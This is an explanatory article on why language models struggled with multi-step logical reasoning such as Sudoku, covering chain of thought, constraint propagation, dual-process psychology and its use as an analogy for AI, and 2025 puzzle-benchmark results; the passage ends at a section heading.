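# Limits of language models on multi-step logical reasoning, and the System 1 and System 2 explanation

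## What is multi-step logical reasoning, and why is Sudoku used to test it?

Multi-step logical reasoning means drawing a conclusion through a series of inferences in which later ones depend on earlier ones. Checking a mathematical proof requires it, as does fitting forty classes into a school timetable. Language models, the neural networks behind systems such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, remained poor at it for years after they could write fluent prose. One popular explanation, borrowed from psychology, is that the models have a fast, intuitive "System 1" but lack a slow, deliberate "System 2". Researchers have tested both the weakness and the explanation with logic puzzles, very often Sudoku.

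### How a language model produces an answer

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each of which may be a word, part of a word or a single digit. Its neural network uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. Software then picks one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again. Each run, called a forward pass, goes through the same number of layers, however hard the next token is to predict. Writing a solved 4 by 4 Sudoku grid at one token per digit takes sixteen passes, and the model cannot go back and change a digit it has already written.

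A chain of thought is the working a model writes out before its answer. Each token of the working becomes input to later forward passes, so one pass can build on the result of another. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) explain that chain of thought helps because it adds steps that happen one after another, while a wider network only does more at once. Theorists have proved limits on what one forward pass can compute. When a model replies with the answer alone, it has only the passes that produce the answer.

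An ordinary model may write a short chain of thought if the user asks for one. A reasoning model writes a long one by default because its developers trained it to, usually through reinforcement learning, which strengthens rewarded behaviour, such as giving a correct final answer. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, was an early example. Its chain of thought includes false starts and corrections, which let the model recover from a bad step even though it cannot erase it. Many reasoning models have a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much they may write and therefore how much inference-time compute (computation done while answering) they use.

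### Deduction, and the length and depth of a chain

*Deductive reasoning* (Johnson-Laird, 2010) defines its subject as "the mental process of making inferences that are logical". An inference is logical, or logically valid, if its conclusion cannot be false while its premises are true. A deduction chain is a series of such inferences in which later steps depend on earlier results.

A chain of reasoning has a length, which is the total number of steps, and a depth, which is the number of steps that must come one after another. Twenty separate sums have a length of twenty but a depth of one, because none depends on another's answer, so several people could finish them faster by dividing them up. A treasure hunt with twenty clues, each hidden where the previous one points, has a depth of twenty, so extra people wouldn't speed it up.

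Liu and colleagues use Sudoku to illustrate this point. A solver can fill many blanks in an easy puzzle independently, but each blank in a hard puzzle depends on others, so more processors do not help even if the total work is the same. The comparison should be read only as an illustration, as they intend, because a puzzle's depth depends partly on what counts as a single step.

### A 4 by 4 puzzle, cell by cell

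In a 4 by 4 Sudoku, each row, each column and each 2 by 2 box must contain the digits 1 to 4 once each. Here is one with five digits given:

```
1 _ _ 4
_ _ 1 _
2 _ _ _
_ 3 _ _
```

The notation r1c2 means the cell in row 1, column 2. The simplest rule of inference is to find an empty cell whose row, column and box together contain three of the four digits, and fill in the fourth. At the start, this rule applies to only two cells. Filling them makes it apply to five more, and filling those five determines the rest.

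| Round | Cell | Digit | What rules out the other digits | Earlier entry it rests on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | r1c2 | 2 | 1 and 4 in the row, 3 in the column | none |
| 1 | r4c1 | 4 | 3 in the row, 1 and 2 in the column | none |
| 2 | r1c3 | 3 | 1, 2 and 4 in the row | r1c2 |
| 2 | r2c2 | 4 | 1 in the row, 2 and 3 in the column | r1c2 |
| 2 | r2c1 | 3 | 1, 2 and 4 in the column | r4c1 |
| 2 | r3c2 | 1 | 2 in the row, 3 in the column, 4 in the box | r4c1 |
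| 2 | r4c3 | 2 | 3 and 4 in the row, 1 in the column | r4c1 |
| 3 | r2c4 | 2 | 1 and 3 in the row, 4 in the column | r2c1 |
| 3 | r3c3 | 4 | 2 in the row, 1 and 3 in the column | r1c3 |
| 3 | r3c4 | 3 | 1 and 2 in the row, 4 in the column | r3c2 |
| 3 | r4c4 | 1 | 2, 3 and 4 in the row | r4c3 |

The solution is 1234, 3412, 2143, 4321. The chain has a length of eleven and a depth of three. A solver could also use a second rule: if a digit has only one possible place left in a row, column or box, it goes there. For instance, row 1 is missing a 3, and column 2 already has one, so the 3 must go in r1c3 rather than r1c2. With both rules, six cells can be filled at the start and the other five in the next step, so the same puzzle now has a depth of two.

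The order of deduction also differs from the order of writing. On the route in the table, the 3 at the start of row 2 depends on the 4 at the start of row 4. A model that prints the grid from top to bottom without first writing out its working has to produce the 3 eight digits before the 4.

Mistakes spread along the same dependencies. At the outset r2c4 could be 2 or 3 for all that the given digits show directly. Suppose a solver writes 3, which breaks no rule, and carries on with the first rule wherever it applies. Eight more entries follow, each a valid inference from what is on the page:

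```
1 ? 2 4
4 2 1 3
2 4 3 1
? 3 4 2
```

All nine new entries are wrong, but every completed row, column and box obeys the rules. The contradictions appear only in the two remaining cells. r1c2 needs a 3, but column 2 already has one, and r4c1 needs a 1, but column 1 already has one. A solver that checked the open cells after every move would have found a contradiction much earlier, because a 4 at r2c1 leaves no valid digit for r4c1. The number of wrong entries therefore depends on both the first error and how soon the solver checks for contradictions.

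### Constraint propagation, guessing and backtracking

Sudoku is a constraint satisfaction problem, which means the solver must assign values that satisfy every rule in a set. Constraint propagation is the repeated use of the rules to eliminate values without guessing. Pelánek (2014) notes in *Difficulty Rating of Sudoku Puzzles* that the two rules above are enough to solve most published 9 by 9 puzzles rated easy or mild.

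The same two rules are not enough to solve harder puzzles. Norvig (2006), in *Solving Every Sudoku Puzzle*, wrote a short program based on them. The rules alone solved an easy puzzle, but on the first of a list of hard ones they left 61 of the 81 squares open, with about 4.6 × 10<sup>38</sup> combinations of the remaining candidates, far too many to try. The program instead picks a square with as few candidates as possible, guesses one, and propagates the consequences. If some square runs out of candidates, the guess was wrong, and the program backtracks, undoing the guess and everything that followed from it before trying the next candidate. In the hard puzzle, one square could hold 6 or 9, and 9 soon led to a contradiction, which ruled out half of the combinations at once. In the end, the program needed to look at only 25 possibilities.

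The method needs all three parts. Without backtracking, a program could not recover from its first wrong guess. Propagation keeps the number of guesses down. In solver tests by t-dillon, in *Nerd Sniped*, a plain search averaged 22 million guesses per puzzle on grids with 17 given digits, while fast solvers averaged one or two. A program that never guessed would need far more inference rules. This is possible in principle, and Lee, Goodwin and Johnson-Laird write in *The Psychology of Su Doku Problems* that Sudokus can be solved by pure deduction. Guessing can also be a form of deduction, since supposing a digit, deriving a contradiction and rejecting the digit is logically valid. Pelánek treats many of the advanced techniques that players learn as shortcuts for this kind of what-if reasoning.

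Backtracking adds more to the length of the work than to its depth, because two rival guesses do not depend on each other and two computers could explore them in parallel. A model writing one chain of thought has to explore them one at a time. It also has to track which conclusions depend on which guess, which rdehaan, in *Solving hard Sudokus really quickly*, describes as a lot of administration with pen and paper but easy for a computer. After a wrong guess, an ordinary program restores a saved copy of the grid, while a language model has to work from its own earlier text, including abandoned branches, and pick out the parts that still hold.

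### What NP-completeness does and does not imply

In *Complexity and Completeness of Finding Another Solution and Its Application to Puzzles*, Yato and Seta (2003) proved that generalised Sudoku, in which the grid can be any size *n*² by *n*², is NP-complete. The newspaper version has *n* = 3. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, in time that grows only as a power of the problem's size. An NP-complete problem is one of the hardest in NP, because a quick method for solving it would yield a quick method for every problem in the class.

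The usual proof that Sudoku is NP-complete translates another NP-complete problem into Sudoku. *NP-completeness of SUDOKU*, a University of Oxford course page, starts from the problem of completing a partly filled Latin square, a grid in which no row or column repeats a number. The page embeds a 4 by 4 Latin square in a 16 by 16 Sudoku and fills the remaining cells so that completing the Sudoku completes the square. A quick method for all Sudokus would therefore also work for all Latin squares.

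So unless P equals NP, which remains an open question, no method can solve every Sudoku of every size in time that grows only as a power of the size. NP-completeness describes how the worst case grows with the size of the grid, so it implies nothing about the difficulty of the 9 by 9 grid, whose size is fixed. Norvig's program took less than a fifth of a second on every puzzle in its published lists. The fast solvers that t-dillon tested on collections of the hardest known puzzles averaged under 0.2 milliseconds and some 100 to 370 guesses per puzzle. An unlucky order of guesses can still slow a solver down. Norvig's program took 189 seconds on one random grid, which had several solutions and so was not a proper Sudoku, but when he shuffled the order in which it tried digits, 27 of 30 runs finished in under 0.02 seconds.

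Sudoku's NP-completeness therefore does not excuse a language model's failure on a 9 by 9 puzzle. Models do have more trouble with larger grids. *Message Passing Enables Efficient Reasoning*, a paper on splitting a model's reasoning into parallel threads, found that GPT-5 Pro, now an older model, solved 4 of 20 puzzles at 25 by 25. But such a grid has 625 cells, and the difficulty of keeping track of them may alone explain the result.

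### Why researchers use the puzzle

Sudoku's rules fit in one sentence, and a short program can check an answer. Seely, Imajuku and colleagues (2025) built *Sudoku-Bench*, a test that uses unusual Sudoku variants. They value the puzzles' compact text format and single solution, which make it clear whether a model was right. To guarantee a single solution, Maiya, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Puzzle Solutions in Natural Language*, made 6 by 6 puzzles by removing digits from a solved grid and using a logic solver to confirm after each removal that only one solution remained.

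Partial answers are as easy to check as complete ones. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) use this in *FINEREASON*, which shows models half-filled grids and asks whether a solution is still possible and what the next move should be, including going back a step. They also had to tell the models not to solve the puzzles by programming, because the models otherwise tended to write a Sudoku solver, which is sensible but reveals little about their own deduction.

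Sudoku difficulty can be graded on more than one scale, but the usual one rates a puzzle by the hardest technique it requires. *Toward a Universal Characterization of Sudoku Puzzle Difficulty* reports, for example, that two strategies are enough to solve the easy *New York Times* puzzles it examined, while the medium and hard ones need at least three. Maiya and colleagues tested a rating of this kind on 20 puzzles and found that it agreed with the average opinion of two human solvers better than the solvers agreed with each other.

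Pelánek had far more data, the solving times of hundreds of people on over 1,700 puzzles from two websites. He found that difficulty depends on how hard the individual steps are and how many steps are available to the solver at any moment. The second factor is close to the distinction between length and depth, since a solver with few available steps has to take them in sequence. Measures that combined both factors with existing ratings correlated with solving time at 0.84 and 0.95 on the two sites. The number of backtracking steps a program needed correlated at only 0.16 and 0.25, and the number of given digits did hardly better. Puzzles ranked as hard by how much a program backtracks are therefore hard in a different sense from a newspaper's "fiendish" puzzles, and a model's score on one set does not translate into a score on the other.

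Sudoku leaves out most of what makes reasoning difficult outside puzzles. Every premise is given and certain, no word is ambiguous, and background knowledge doesn't help. A doctor or a judge has to decide which facts matter and how far to trust them before deducing anything. The psychologists who studied Sudoku players took the game as evidence that people can reason about "abstract matters remote from our mundane life", in a passage that the British Psychological Society quotes. Some variants in *Sudoku-Bench* restore a little of this difficulty because their rules are written in ordinary language that a solver must first interpret.

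A wrong grid also does not show whether the model reasoned badly or misread the puzzle. The digits of a column are far apart when the puzzle is written as text, so the model may have misread a column.

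## What do System 1 and System 2 mean, and how were they applied to language models?

The System 1 and System 2 explanation comes from dual-process theory, the view in psychology that intuition and deliberation are distinct kinds of thinking. Güss and Powell (2026) still rank it among the most influential theories in cognitive psychology, but psychologists disagree about what separates the two kinds of thinking, and even about whether there are two. Writers on AI have mostly adopted the popular version of the theory.

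### Errors that come quickly to mind

The modern theory grew out of a card puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides are A, D, 3 and 7. People must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with an A on one side has a 3 on the other. The answer is A and 7, because an A behind the 7 would break the rule and nothing behind the 3 could. Only about one person in ten chooses those two. Most choose A alone or A and 3, the symbols that appear in the rule. People who made these choices still defended them by appealing to the logic of the task, as Evans and Stanovich (2013) recount in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*. In a 1975 paper, Wason and Jonathan Evans proposed that one process picks the cards and another comes up with the reasons. Evans believes the paper laid the groundwork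 for later work, Social Science Space reports.

Steven Sloman proposed a similar theory in 1996, in which an associative process and a rule-based one run side by side and can leave a person believing two contradictory answers at once. In 1999, Keith Stanovich brought together a dozen or so such theories and used the neutral labels System 1 and System 2 for the properties they had in common. Daniel Kahneman's bestseller *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) made the labels famous. In Kahneman's account, unlike Sloman's, System 1 first supplies a default answer, which System 2 may or may not correct. Evans and Stanovich hold the same view.

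Their account fits a well-known question from a test by Shane Frederick. A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. What does the ball cost? Most people answer 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. If the ball costs *b* dollars, then *b* + (*b* + 1) = 1.10, so the ball costs 5 cents. On the standard account, System 1 subtracts the dollar from the total, and System 2 catches the mistake if it engages at all.

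A syllogism, an argument with two premises and a conclusion, can also have a tempting wrong answer. For example, one syllogism has the premises that no addictive things are inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive. It concludes that some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is tempting because it is true in the real world, but it doesn't follow from the premises. If the only addictive things were expensive cigarettes, and some cheap cigarettes were not addictive, both premises would be true and the conclusion would be false. In experiments that Evans and two colleagues published in 1983, participants accepted this argument as valid 71% of the time. They accepted another argument of the same form only 10% of the time, because its conclusion, that some millionaires are not rich, was unbelievable. Belief also affected their judgement of valid arguments, of which they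 accepted 89% when the conclusion was believable and 56% when it was unbelievable.

Evans and Stanovich concede that a single process could weigh both belief and logic, so the influence of belief does not by itself show that there are two processes. They rely instead on experiments that interfere with deliberate thought. When people had to answer quickly, or had to hold something else in memory while they reasoned, their logical accuracy fell and their reliance on belief rose. If the interference had only made the task harder, people would have guessed more, and guessing would have weakened the influence of belief too. Brain imaging and comparisons between people of different ability also support the two-process account. People of higher ability were better at resisting believable conclusions, but only when the experimenters told them to reason logically.

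### What defines deliberate thought

Evans and Stanovich define deliberate thought, which they call Type 2 processing, by two features. It draws on working memory, the limited store in which a person holds and manipulates information during a task. It also involves what Stanovich calls cognitive decoupling, the ability to reason about a supposition without confusing it with what one believes. Type 1 processing is autonomous, meaning it runs whenever its trigger appears and makes little demand on working memory. Popular accounts describe System 1 as fast, automatic, unconscious, associative and prone to bias, and System 2 as the reverse. Evans and Stanovich reject this list as a definition and treat its other properties as correlates, which tend to go with one type under certain conditions but need not.

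Backtracking in Sudoku is a good example of decoupling, because a solver can undo a wrong guess only if they kept its consequences separate from the digits that are certain.

Under this definition, speed does not distinguish the two types. People can do Type 2 thinking quickly and carelessly, and Evans lists the belief that fast thinking must be Type 1 as a common fallacy about the theory. It is also a fallacy that intuition is always wrong and deliberation always right. Long practice can make a skill both automatic and reliable, and someone deliberating may apply the wrong rule. Evans and Stanovich also stopped using the word "System" because it suggests that exactly two brain systems produce the two types of thinking. Type 1 processing alone includes some emotional responses, conditioning and thoroughly practised skills, which may have little in common except that they are automatic.

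A definition this narrow may leave little difference between the theory and its rivals. According to *Only One?* (2013), a commentary on the article, Evans and Stanovich's resulting model resembles the single-process account they oppose.

### Do the features go together?

David Melnikoff and John Bargh doubt that the features on the popular list even tend to occur together. In *The Insidious Number Two* (2018), they restate an argument they had made earlier that year about whether a process is conscious, efficient, intentional and controllable. They argue that nobody has shown that these four features correlate, and that there are good reasons to think they don't. *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, collects some of their examples. A skilled typist does not consciously monitor each keystroke, which sounds like System 1, but never starts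 typing without meaning to, which sounds like System 2. Even the bat-and-ball problem has features of both. The answer of 10 cents is uncontrollable, since no experimenter has found a way to make people think of 8 or 13 cents first, but it occurs only to someone who intends to solve the problem.

Evans, Stanovich and three other psychologists replied that a dual-process theory needs only one defining difference, so it isn't refuted if the other features don't always occur together. Melnikoff and Bargh answered that a defining feature that correlates with nothing else can't be used to make predictions. They also quoted passages in which their opponents describe Type 1 as fast and undemanding and Type 2 as slow and effortful.

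Some features probably occur together in people. Time pressure and memory load have the same effect on reasoning about syllogisms, which suggests that answers relying on working memory also take longer. But Evans and Stanovich expect such correlations only under particular conditions, and nobody has established that those conditions hold for a neural network. A network's quick answer is therefore no evidence that the network is biased or that it cannot reason from a supposition.

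### Can intuition get the right answer?

Wim De Neys, who had joined Evans and Stanovich in that reply, has since challenged another assumption. De Neys (2022), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, calls it exclusivity, the idea that only deliberation can produce some answers, such as 5 cents in the bat-and-ball problem. Experimenters test this by asking participants to answer the same problem twice, first as fast as they can, usually against a deadline or while memorising something else, and then with as much time as they like. If exclusivity held, people whose final answer is 5 cents should have answered 10 cents at first, but they typically answered 5 cents both times.

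Other evidence also counts against exclusivity. In a large study of reasoning biases, Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2020) found that limiting people's chance to deliberate lowered their accuracy only from 62% to 52%. People who fall for the trap in a problem also tend to be slower and less confident than they are on a version without the trap, which suggests that they partly notice the conflict. De Neys concedes that no experiment can rule out a moment's deliberation before the first answer, so exclusivity can't be refuted outright. Exclusivity may also hold in other areas of thinking. In *A view from mindreading on fast-and-slow thinking*, Low, Butterfill and Michael (2023) see abundant evidence for it in research on mindreading, the everyday ability to work out what other people think.

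Exclusivity also makes it hard to explain why anyone starts deliberating. If System 2 starts when its answer conflicts with System 1's, it must already be running, because detecting the conflict requires its answer. If both systems always run instead, people waste effort on easy questions and must wait for the slow answer before they can trust the quick one.

De Neys avoids the problem by letting System 1 produce the tempting answer and the correct one as rival intuitions. Adults have met the relevant principles at school and in daily life, often enough for some of them to become automatic. Each intuition has a strength between 0 and 1, and De Neys suggests that the uncertainty *U* might be

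*U* = 1 − |*I*<sub>1</sub> − *I*<sub>2</sub>|

where *I*<sub>1</sub> and *I*<sub>2</sub> are the two strengths. Deliberation begins when *U* rises above a threshold and ends when it falls below it again. For example, someone with a strong pull towards 10 cents (0.9) and a weak one towards 5 cents (0.2) has an uncertainty of 0.3 and may answer at once. With strengths of 0.7 and 0.6, the uncertainty is 0.9 and the person will probably stop to think. Thinking then strengthens or weakens the intuitions, which changes *U*. If no intuition comes to mind at all, *U* is 1, so a completely new problem always sets off deliberation.

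Frankish (2023), in *Toward dual-process theory 3.0*, goes further and proposes that System 1 not only starts deliberate thinking but also generates and sustains it. The LessWrong post reaches a similar position using one of Kahneman's examples. Calculating 17 × 24 is a System 2 task, but a person does it through steps that come more or less automatically, such as 10 × 24 = 240, and holds the results in working memory. Deliberate thought would then consist largely of intuitive steps, plus a memory for their results.

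In the popular version of the two-system theory, a language model with only System 1 lacks the faculty of deliberation. But if deliberation is a chain of intuitive steps plus a memory, a model that writes out its working may already have the main components, and how well it combines them is an open question.

### How people solve Sudoku

Sudoku looks like a clear case of System 2 work. In *The psychological puzzle of Sudoku*, Lee, Goodwin and Johnson-Laird (2008) accept that intuition may play a part but consider deliberation decisive. They base this on an analysis of the puzzle, which can be solved by deduction alone. Their three experiments did not test the dual-process account directly, because none put extra load on people's memory or compared hurried with unhurried solvers. The experiments do show in some detail how beginners approach a puzzle.

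In the first experiment, ten students in Hong Kong who had never tried a Sudoku spent fifteen minutes on each of three puzzles. They knew only the rules and had to write down a reason for every digit. On average they got about two digits right per puzzle, whether it was mild, difficult or fiendish. Overall, 28% of the digits they entered were wrong, and individual error rates ranged from zero to three-quarters. They still worked out usable methods for themselves. In 83% of their inferences they used what Lee and colleagues call simple tactics, which lead from digits already in the grid to a new one. When a new digit made a further inference possible, they followed it up 87% of the time instead of looking elsewhere in the grid.

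According to Lee and colleagues, a single step is harder when a solver has to consider more rows, columns and boxes together. In their second experiment, 18 students at Princeton tried to work out the digit in one marked cell at a time. When the digit had to go in that cell because other places in its box were ruled out, success fell from 67% with two such constraints to 50% with four, and average times rose from about two minutes to nearly three. Only the trend in times was statistically reliable. Students seldom guessed when they failed, writing no digit in 84% of those cases.

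Simple tactics are not enough to solve harder puzzles. Lee and colleagues used a program to count how many digits a solver could deduce at each stage of a puzzle, and the average fell from 4.3 for easy puzzles to 1.3 for fiendish ones. At many stages of a fiendish puzzle, the solver cannot deduce any new digit and can only rule out possibilities, which requires a record of the digits each cell could still hold.

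The third experiment measured how much such a record helps. Some of its 20 participants saw lists of possible digits in the cells, and others saw the same cells blank.

| What the solver must notice | Correct with possibilities listed | Correct with blank cells |
|---|---|---|
| Two digits must fill two cells (fewer constraints) | 85% | 70% |
| Two digits must fill two cells (more constraints) | 75% | 30% |
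| One digit must go in one of two cells, which may have other possibilities | 50% | 25% |

The groups were small, but the difference between them was reliable. Much of the difficulty evidently lay in working out and remembering the possibilities, and notes on paper removed that difficulty. People solving a hard Sudoku thus rely partly on a written record, which a language model lacks when it answers without writing out its steps.

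People also benefit from seeing the grid. Lee and colleagues point out that its layout makes the rows and columns easy to perceive, and that deductions would become cumbersome if a solver had to turn the grid into a single line of language. A model given a Sudoku as text starts from such a line. If it does worse than a person with a pencil, the cause may be the text format or the lack of written notes as well as the reasoning. A fairer comparison would have the person listen to the puzzle and then recite the finished grid from top to bottom.

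### From psychology to AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, brought the two terms to the attention of AI researchers in his December 2019 NeurIPS lecture, "From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning". He argued that neural networks had become good at intuitive tasks such as perception, and that researchers should now extend them to conscious, step-by-step reasoning that carries over to unfamiliar situations. He was proposing a research programme for neural networks in general, not diagnosing language models in particular.

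Nye, Tessler and colleagues (2021) made that diagnosis in *Improving Coherence and Consistency in Neural Sequence Models with Dual-System, Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*. They gave the bat-and-ball problem to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and it answered 10 cents. When they raised the total to $1.20, $1.30 and $1.70, it answered 20, 30 and 70 cents, but the correct answers are 10, 15 and 35 cents. Each answer was the total minus a dollar, the same mistake people make, so GPT-3 had not just memorised a famous wrong answer.

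To fix this, they added a small program as System 2. GPT-3 writes the next sentence of a story and translates it into a simple command, which the program checks against its record of who is where and who holds what. If Daniel has picked up the apple and GPT-3 writes that Mary drops it, the program rejects the sentence and GPT-3 tries again. In 50 stories of this kind, the program rejected 53% of the proposed sentences. On 200 questions about where things were, GPT-3 alone got 29% right and the combined system got all of them right. In that test, though, the combined system used GPT-3 only for translation, and the program kept track of the facts and supplied the answers.

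The program is also a rather limited version of System 2. It checks each sentence against the earlier ones, but it cannot try out an assumption or go back to revise an earlier sentence. On the 4 by 4 Sudoku with the wrong 3 at r2c4, it would accept the 3 and the eight wrong entries after it, and could then only keep requesting a new digit for a cell where none fits.

The comparison became common in 2023, after GPT-4 appeared. In *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft, who had tested an early version of GPT-4, linked its failures at some arithmetic and writing tasks to the way it produces text one token at a time without planning ahead. In their view, it had impressive fast thinking but lacked a slow component to oversee it. In *Tree of Thoughts*, Shunyu Yao and colleagues likened choosing one token after another to System 1 and proposed a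 search procedure as System 2. Subbarao Kambhampati, who works on automated planning, described language models as a kind of pseudo System 1 that retrieves plausible answers, which something else has to verify. The idea also spread through blogs. In *LLMs as System 1 Thinkers*, Rickard wrote that System 2 thinking was "still reserved for humans" and named chain of thought and tools as scaffolding that developers were building for it.

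These writers agree more on the label than on the remedy. Bengio wanted neural networks themselves to acquire System 2. Nye and colleagues put it in a separate program, and Kambhampati also favors using outside verifiers.

Language models are not always labelled System 1. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, calls them "quintessential System 2 machines", because they write token by token and can produce a chain of thought. Roitman writes for engineers and uses System 1 to mean a specialised model that sorts an email or picks a tool in one or a few forward passes. Both labels make sense in context, since a language model's next token looks quick and automatic compared with a person working on a puzzle, and its full reply looks slow and serial compared with a spam filter. But both rely on speed and serial order, which are only correlates in Evans and Stanovich's scheme,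 and not on whether the model has a working memory or can keep a supposition apart from a fact.

### The argument, premise by premise

A more specific argument, about how language models produce text, lies behind many of these comparisons. In steps, it runs as follows:

1. A language model spends a fixed amount of computation on each token.
2. It cannot change a token once it has written it.
3. A long deduction takes more effort at some steps than at others, and the solver may have to revise earlier steps.
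4. Therefore, a language model will fail at long deductions.

The premise that computation is fixed is true of a single forward pass, but a model computes more over a whole reply when it writes more tokens. The premise that tokens can't be changed is also true, but a model can still correct an earlier digit later in its chain of thought.

How much effort deduction takes depends on the puzzle and on what the solver can do in one step. The worked 4 by 4 example needs no guesses, so a solver who makes no mistakes has nothing to revise, while a hard 9 by 9 puzzle may require many guesses. An inference that takes a beginner several steps may be a single familiar pattern to an expert, and a network might likewise learn through training to make it in one step.

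The argument also needs the premise that the model cannot make up for these limits by writing. This is true when the model must reply with the answer alone, because the setup gives it nowhere to write intermediate steps. When the model can write a chain of thought, whether the premise holds is an empirical question that depends on how reliably the model uses what it has written. The premises also don't specify how long a deduction must be before it exceeds the model's fixed computation. A network with enough layers might solve every 4 by 4 puzzle without writing out any steps and still be unable to solve a 9 by 9 puzzle that way.

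### Three readings and what they predict

The statement that language models have only System 1 may mean any of three things, each needing different evidence: that the models behave like a person relying on intuition, that their networks cannot deliberate, or that this inability causes their failures.

If the comparison is an analogy for behaviour, it predicts that models will make systematic errors resembling people's, as GPT-3 did on the bat-and-ball problem. A model should accept an invalid syllogism more readily if the conclusion is believable, and should do better on a problem once the tempting wrong answer is removed. The analogy predicts much less about Sudoku, because no digit is more believable than another. At most, it predicts wrong digits that fit the most obvious constraint, such as the row, but violate a less obvious one. Models might also make human-like errors simply because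 they learn from text by people who make them.

The architectural reading is that the network's design limits what it can compute. If this is right, models that answer without writing out intermediate steps should fail beyond a certain depth of deduction, and further training or better prompts should not remove the limit. The length of the deduction alone should matter less. Networks of another design, such as those that repeat the same layers as often as a problem requires, should be able to go deeper. What would refute the claim depends on whether the chain of thought counts as part of the system. If it does, a single reasoning model that reliably solves hard puzzles in writing would refute the claim. Otherwise, such a model is not a counterexample, because the claim covers only answers given without written steps.

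The causal interpretation needs more evidence, because a model can have a real limit that didn't cause its failure on a given test. For example, a model that can't backtrack may still fail a puzzle because it misread a column. If the lack of a System 2 causes the failures, then giving the same network room to work and correct itself on the same puzzles should raise its solve rate. The gain should be largest on puzzles that need long chains of deduction or many guesses, and small on puzzles that need neither. Making the grid easier to read should change little. If that alone closed the gap, the cause would be trouble reading the grid, not a missing System 2.

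Psychologists used the same kind of test when they had people hold information in memory while solving syllogisms, but their intervention changed fewer things at once. A chain of thought gives a model more computation and a place to store results, and it also makes the output more like the worked solutions in the training text. A higher solve rate would therefore be consistent with the causal claim, but it wouldn't show which of these the model had lacked.

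## How badly did language models do at Sudoku and other logic puzzles?

In the main puzzle studies of 2025, ordinary language models solved almost nothing beyond the smallest grids. Reasoning models did much better but still failed at most full-sized Sudokus. Nearly all of these models date from 2024 and early 2025, and later ones have done better. In October 2026, leading models solved 44% to 68% of a sample of very hard 9 by 9 Sudokus. The older results remain useful because researchers varied the size and wording of the puzzles and how much working the models could write out, which helps to show what made a puzzle hard for a model.

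### Sudoku on a 6 by 6 grid

Maiya and colleagues, at the University of Colorado, tested five models on 6 by 6 Sudokus with boxes of two rows by three columns. They generated 2,293 puzzles, 93.5% of which were easy enough to solve with only the rule that a digit goes in the one place left for it in a row, column or box. Four of the models were open, so anyone can download and run them, and had between 7 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). These four tried every puzzle. Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-70B solved one each, or 0.04%, and the other two solved none.

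The open models got 22% to 50% of the cells right, but this overstates their performance because the score includes the digits given at the start. Most puzzles gave 9 to 11 of the 36 digits, so a model that only copied them would score 25% to 31%. Mistral-7B scored below that range, at 22%. If Gemma, at 50%, copied all the given digits, it filled about 30% of the blank cells correctly, compared with 17% for random guessing.

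The fifth model, o1-preview, was an early version of OpenAI's first reasoning model. It solved 59 of 100 puzzles drawn at random from the collection. The instructions were to give only the final grid, so the open models had to answer without writing out any steps, while o1-preview could first write a chain of thought that OpenAI hides from users. Some of the gap may therefore come from the chance to work through the puzzle first, and some from o1-preview being a better model in other ways.

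Maiya and colleagues also report that o1-preview solved 65% of a separate set of 20 puzzles, which they chose to include more hard ones. It solved every easy and medium puzzle in that set and 40% of the hardest class, which requires long what-if chains. Its perfect score on the easier puzzles can't be typical, because a model that always solved them would have solved about 93 of the 100 random puzzles, and o1-preview solved 59.

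The 20 puzzles also tested whether o1-preview could explain its solutions. Three people from the project rated the explanations, with two raters per puzzle. They answered with a plain yes only 5% of the time when asked whether an explanation justified the solution. They found 7.5% clear and 2.5% useful for learning how to solve Sudokus. The model usually gave a digit's place without a reason, so a person could not have used the explanation to check the answer. Its hidden chain of thought, which the raters did not see, may have contained reasons.

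### Cells right and puzzles right

*LR2Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) let more models write out their working. It has 850 puzzles of six kinds, including 100 Sudokus at 4 by 4 and 100 at 9 by 9, half of them easy and half hard. Each of the 16 models received instructions to analyse the puzzle step by step, a suggestion to backtrack after a contradiction, and two worked examples. The table shows results for six of the models, averaged over the easy and hard puzzles.

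| Model | 4 by 4: cells right | 4 by 4: puzzles right | 9 by 9: cells right | 9 by 9: puzzles right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 100% | 100% | 41% | 0% |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 100% | 100% | 30% | 0% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview (reasoning) | 68% | 63% | 12% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 29% | 39% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 58% | 11% | 28% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1% | 0% | 1% | 0% |

The two best reasoning models solved every 4 by 4 puzzle, but no model solved any of the 9 by 9 puzzles, even the easy ones.

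The share of cells a model gets right is a poor guide to the share of puzzles it solves. On the 4 by 4 grids, QwQ and GPT-4o had almost the same cell score, but QwQ solved more than twice as many puzzles. QwQ left 29% of the cells unanswered and got nearly all the others right, so it apparently either solved a puzzle or never produced a grid. GPT-4o always produced a full grid, usually with a few mistakes. On the 9 by 9 grids, GPT-4o even got more cells right than o1-preview, which left about a sixth of the cells unanswered.

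One reason for the gap is that a grid counts as solved only if every cell is right. If a solver gets each of 50 blank cells right 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will solve about one grid in 200, because 0.9<sup>50</sup> is roughly 0.005. In a real Sudoku, the mistakes aren't independent. In the 4 by 4 example, one wrong digit led to eight more. A score of 41% of cells right therefore doesn't show whether a model made many bad inferences or only one early on.

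The reasoning models also wrote much more for larger grids. DeepSeek-R1 averaged about 3,200 tokens on a 4 by 4 puzzle and 13,300 on a 9 by 9. Across the collection, Chen and colleagues found that many unfinished answers came from models that ran into a contradiction and then repeated themselves until they reached the length limit.

### Sudoku with unusual rules

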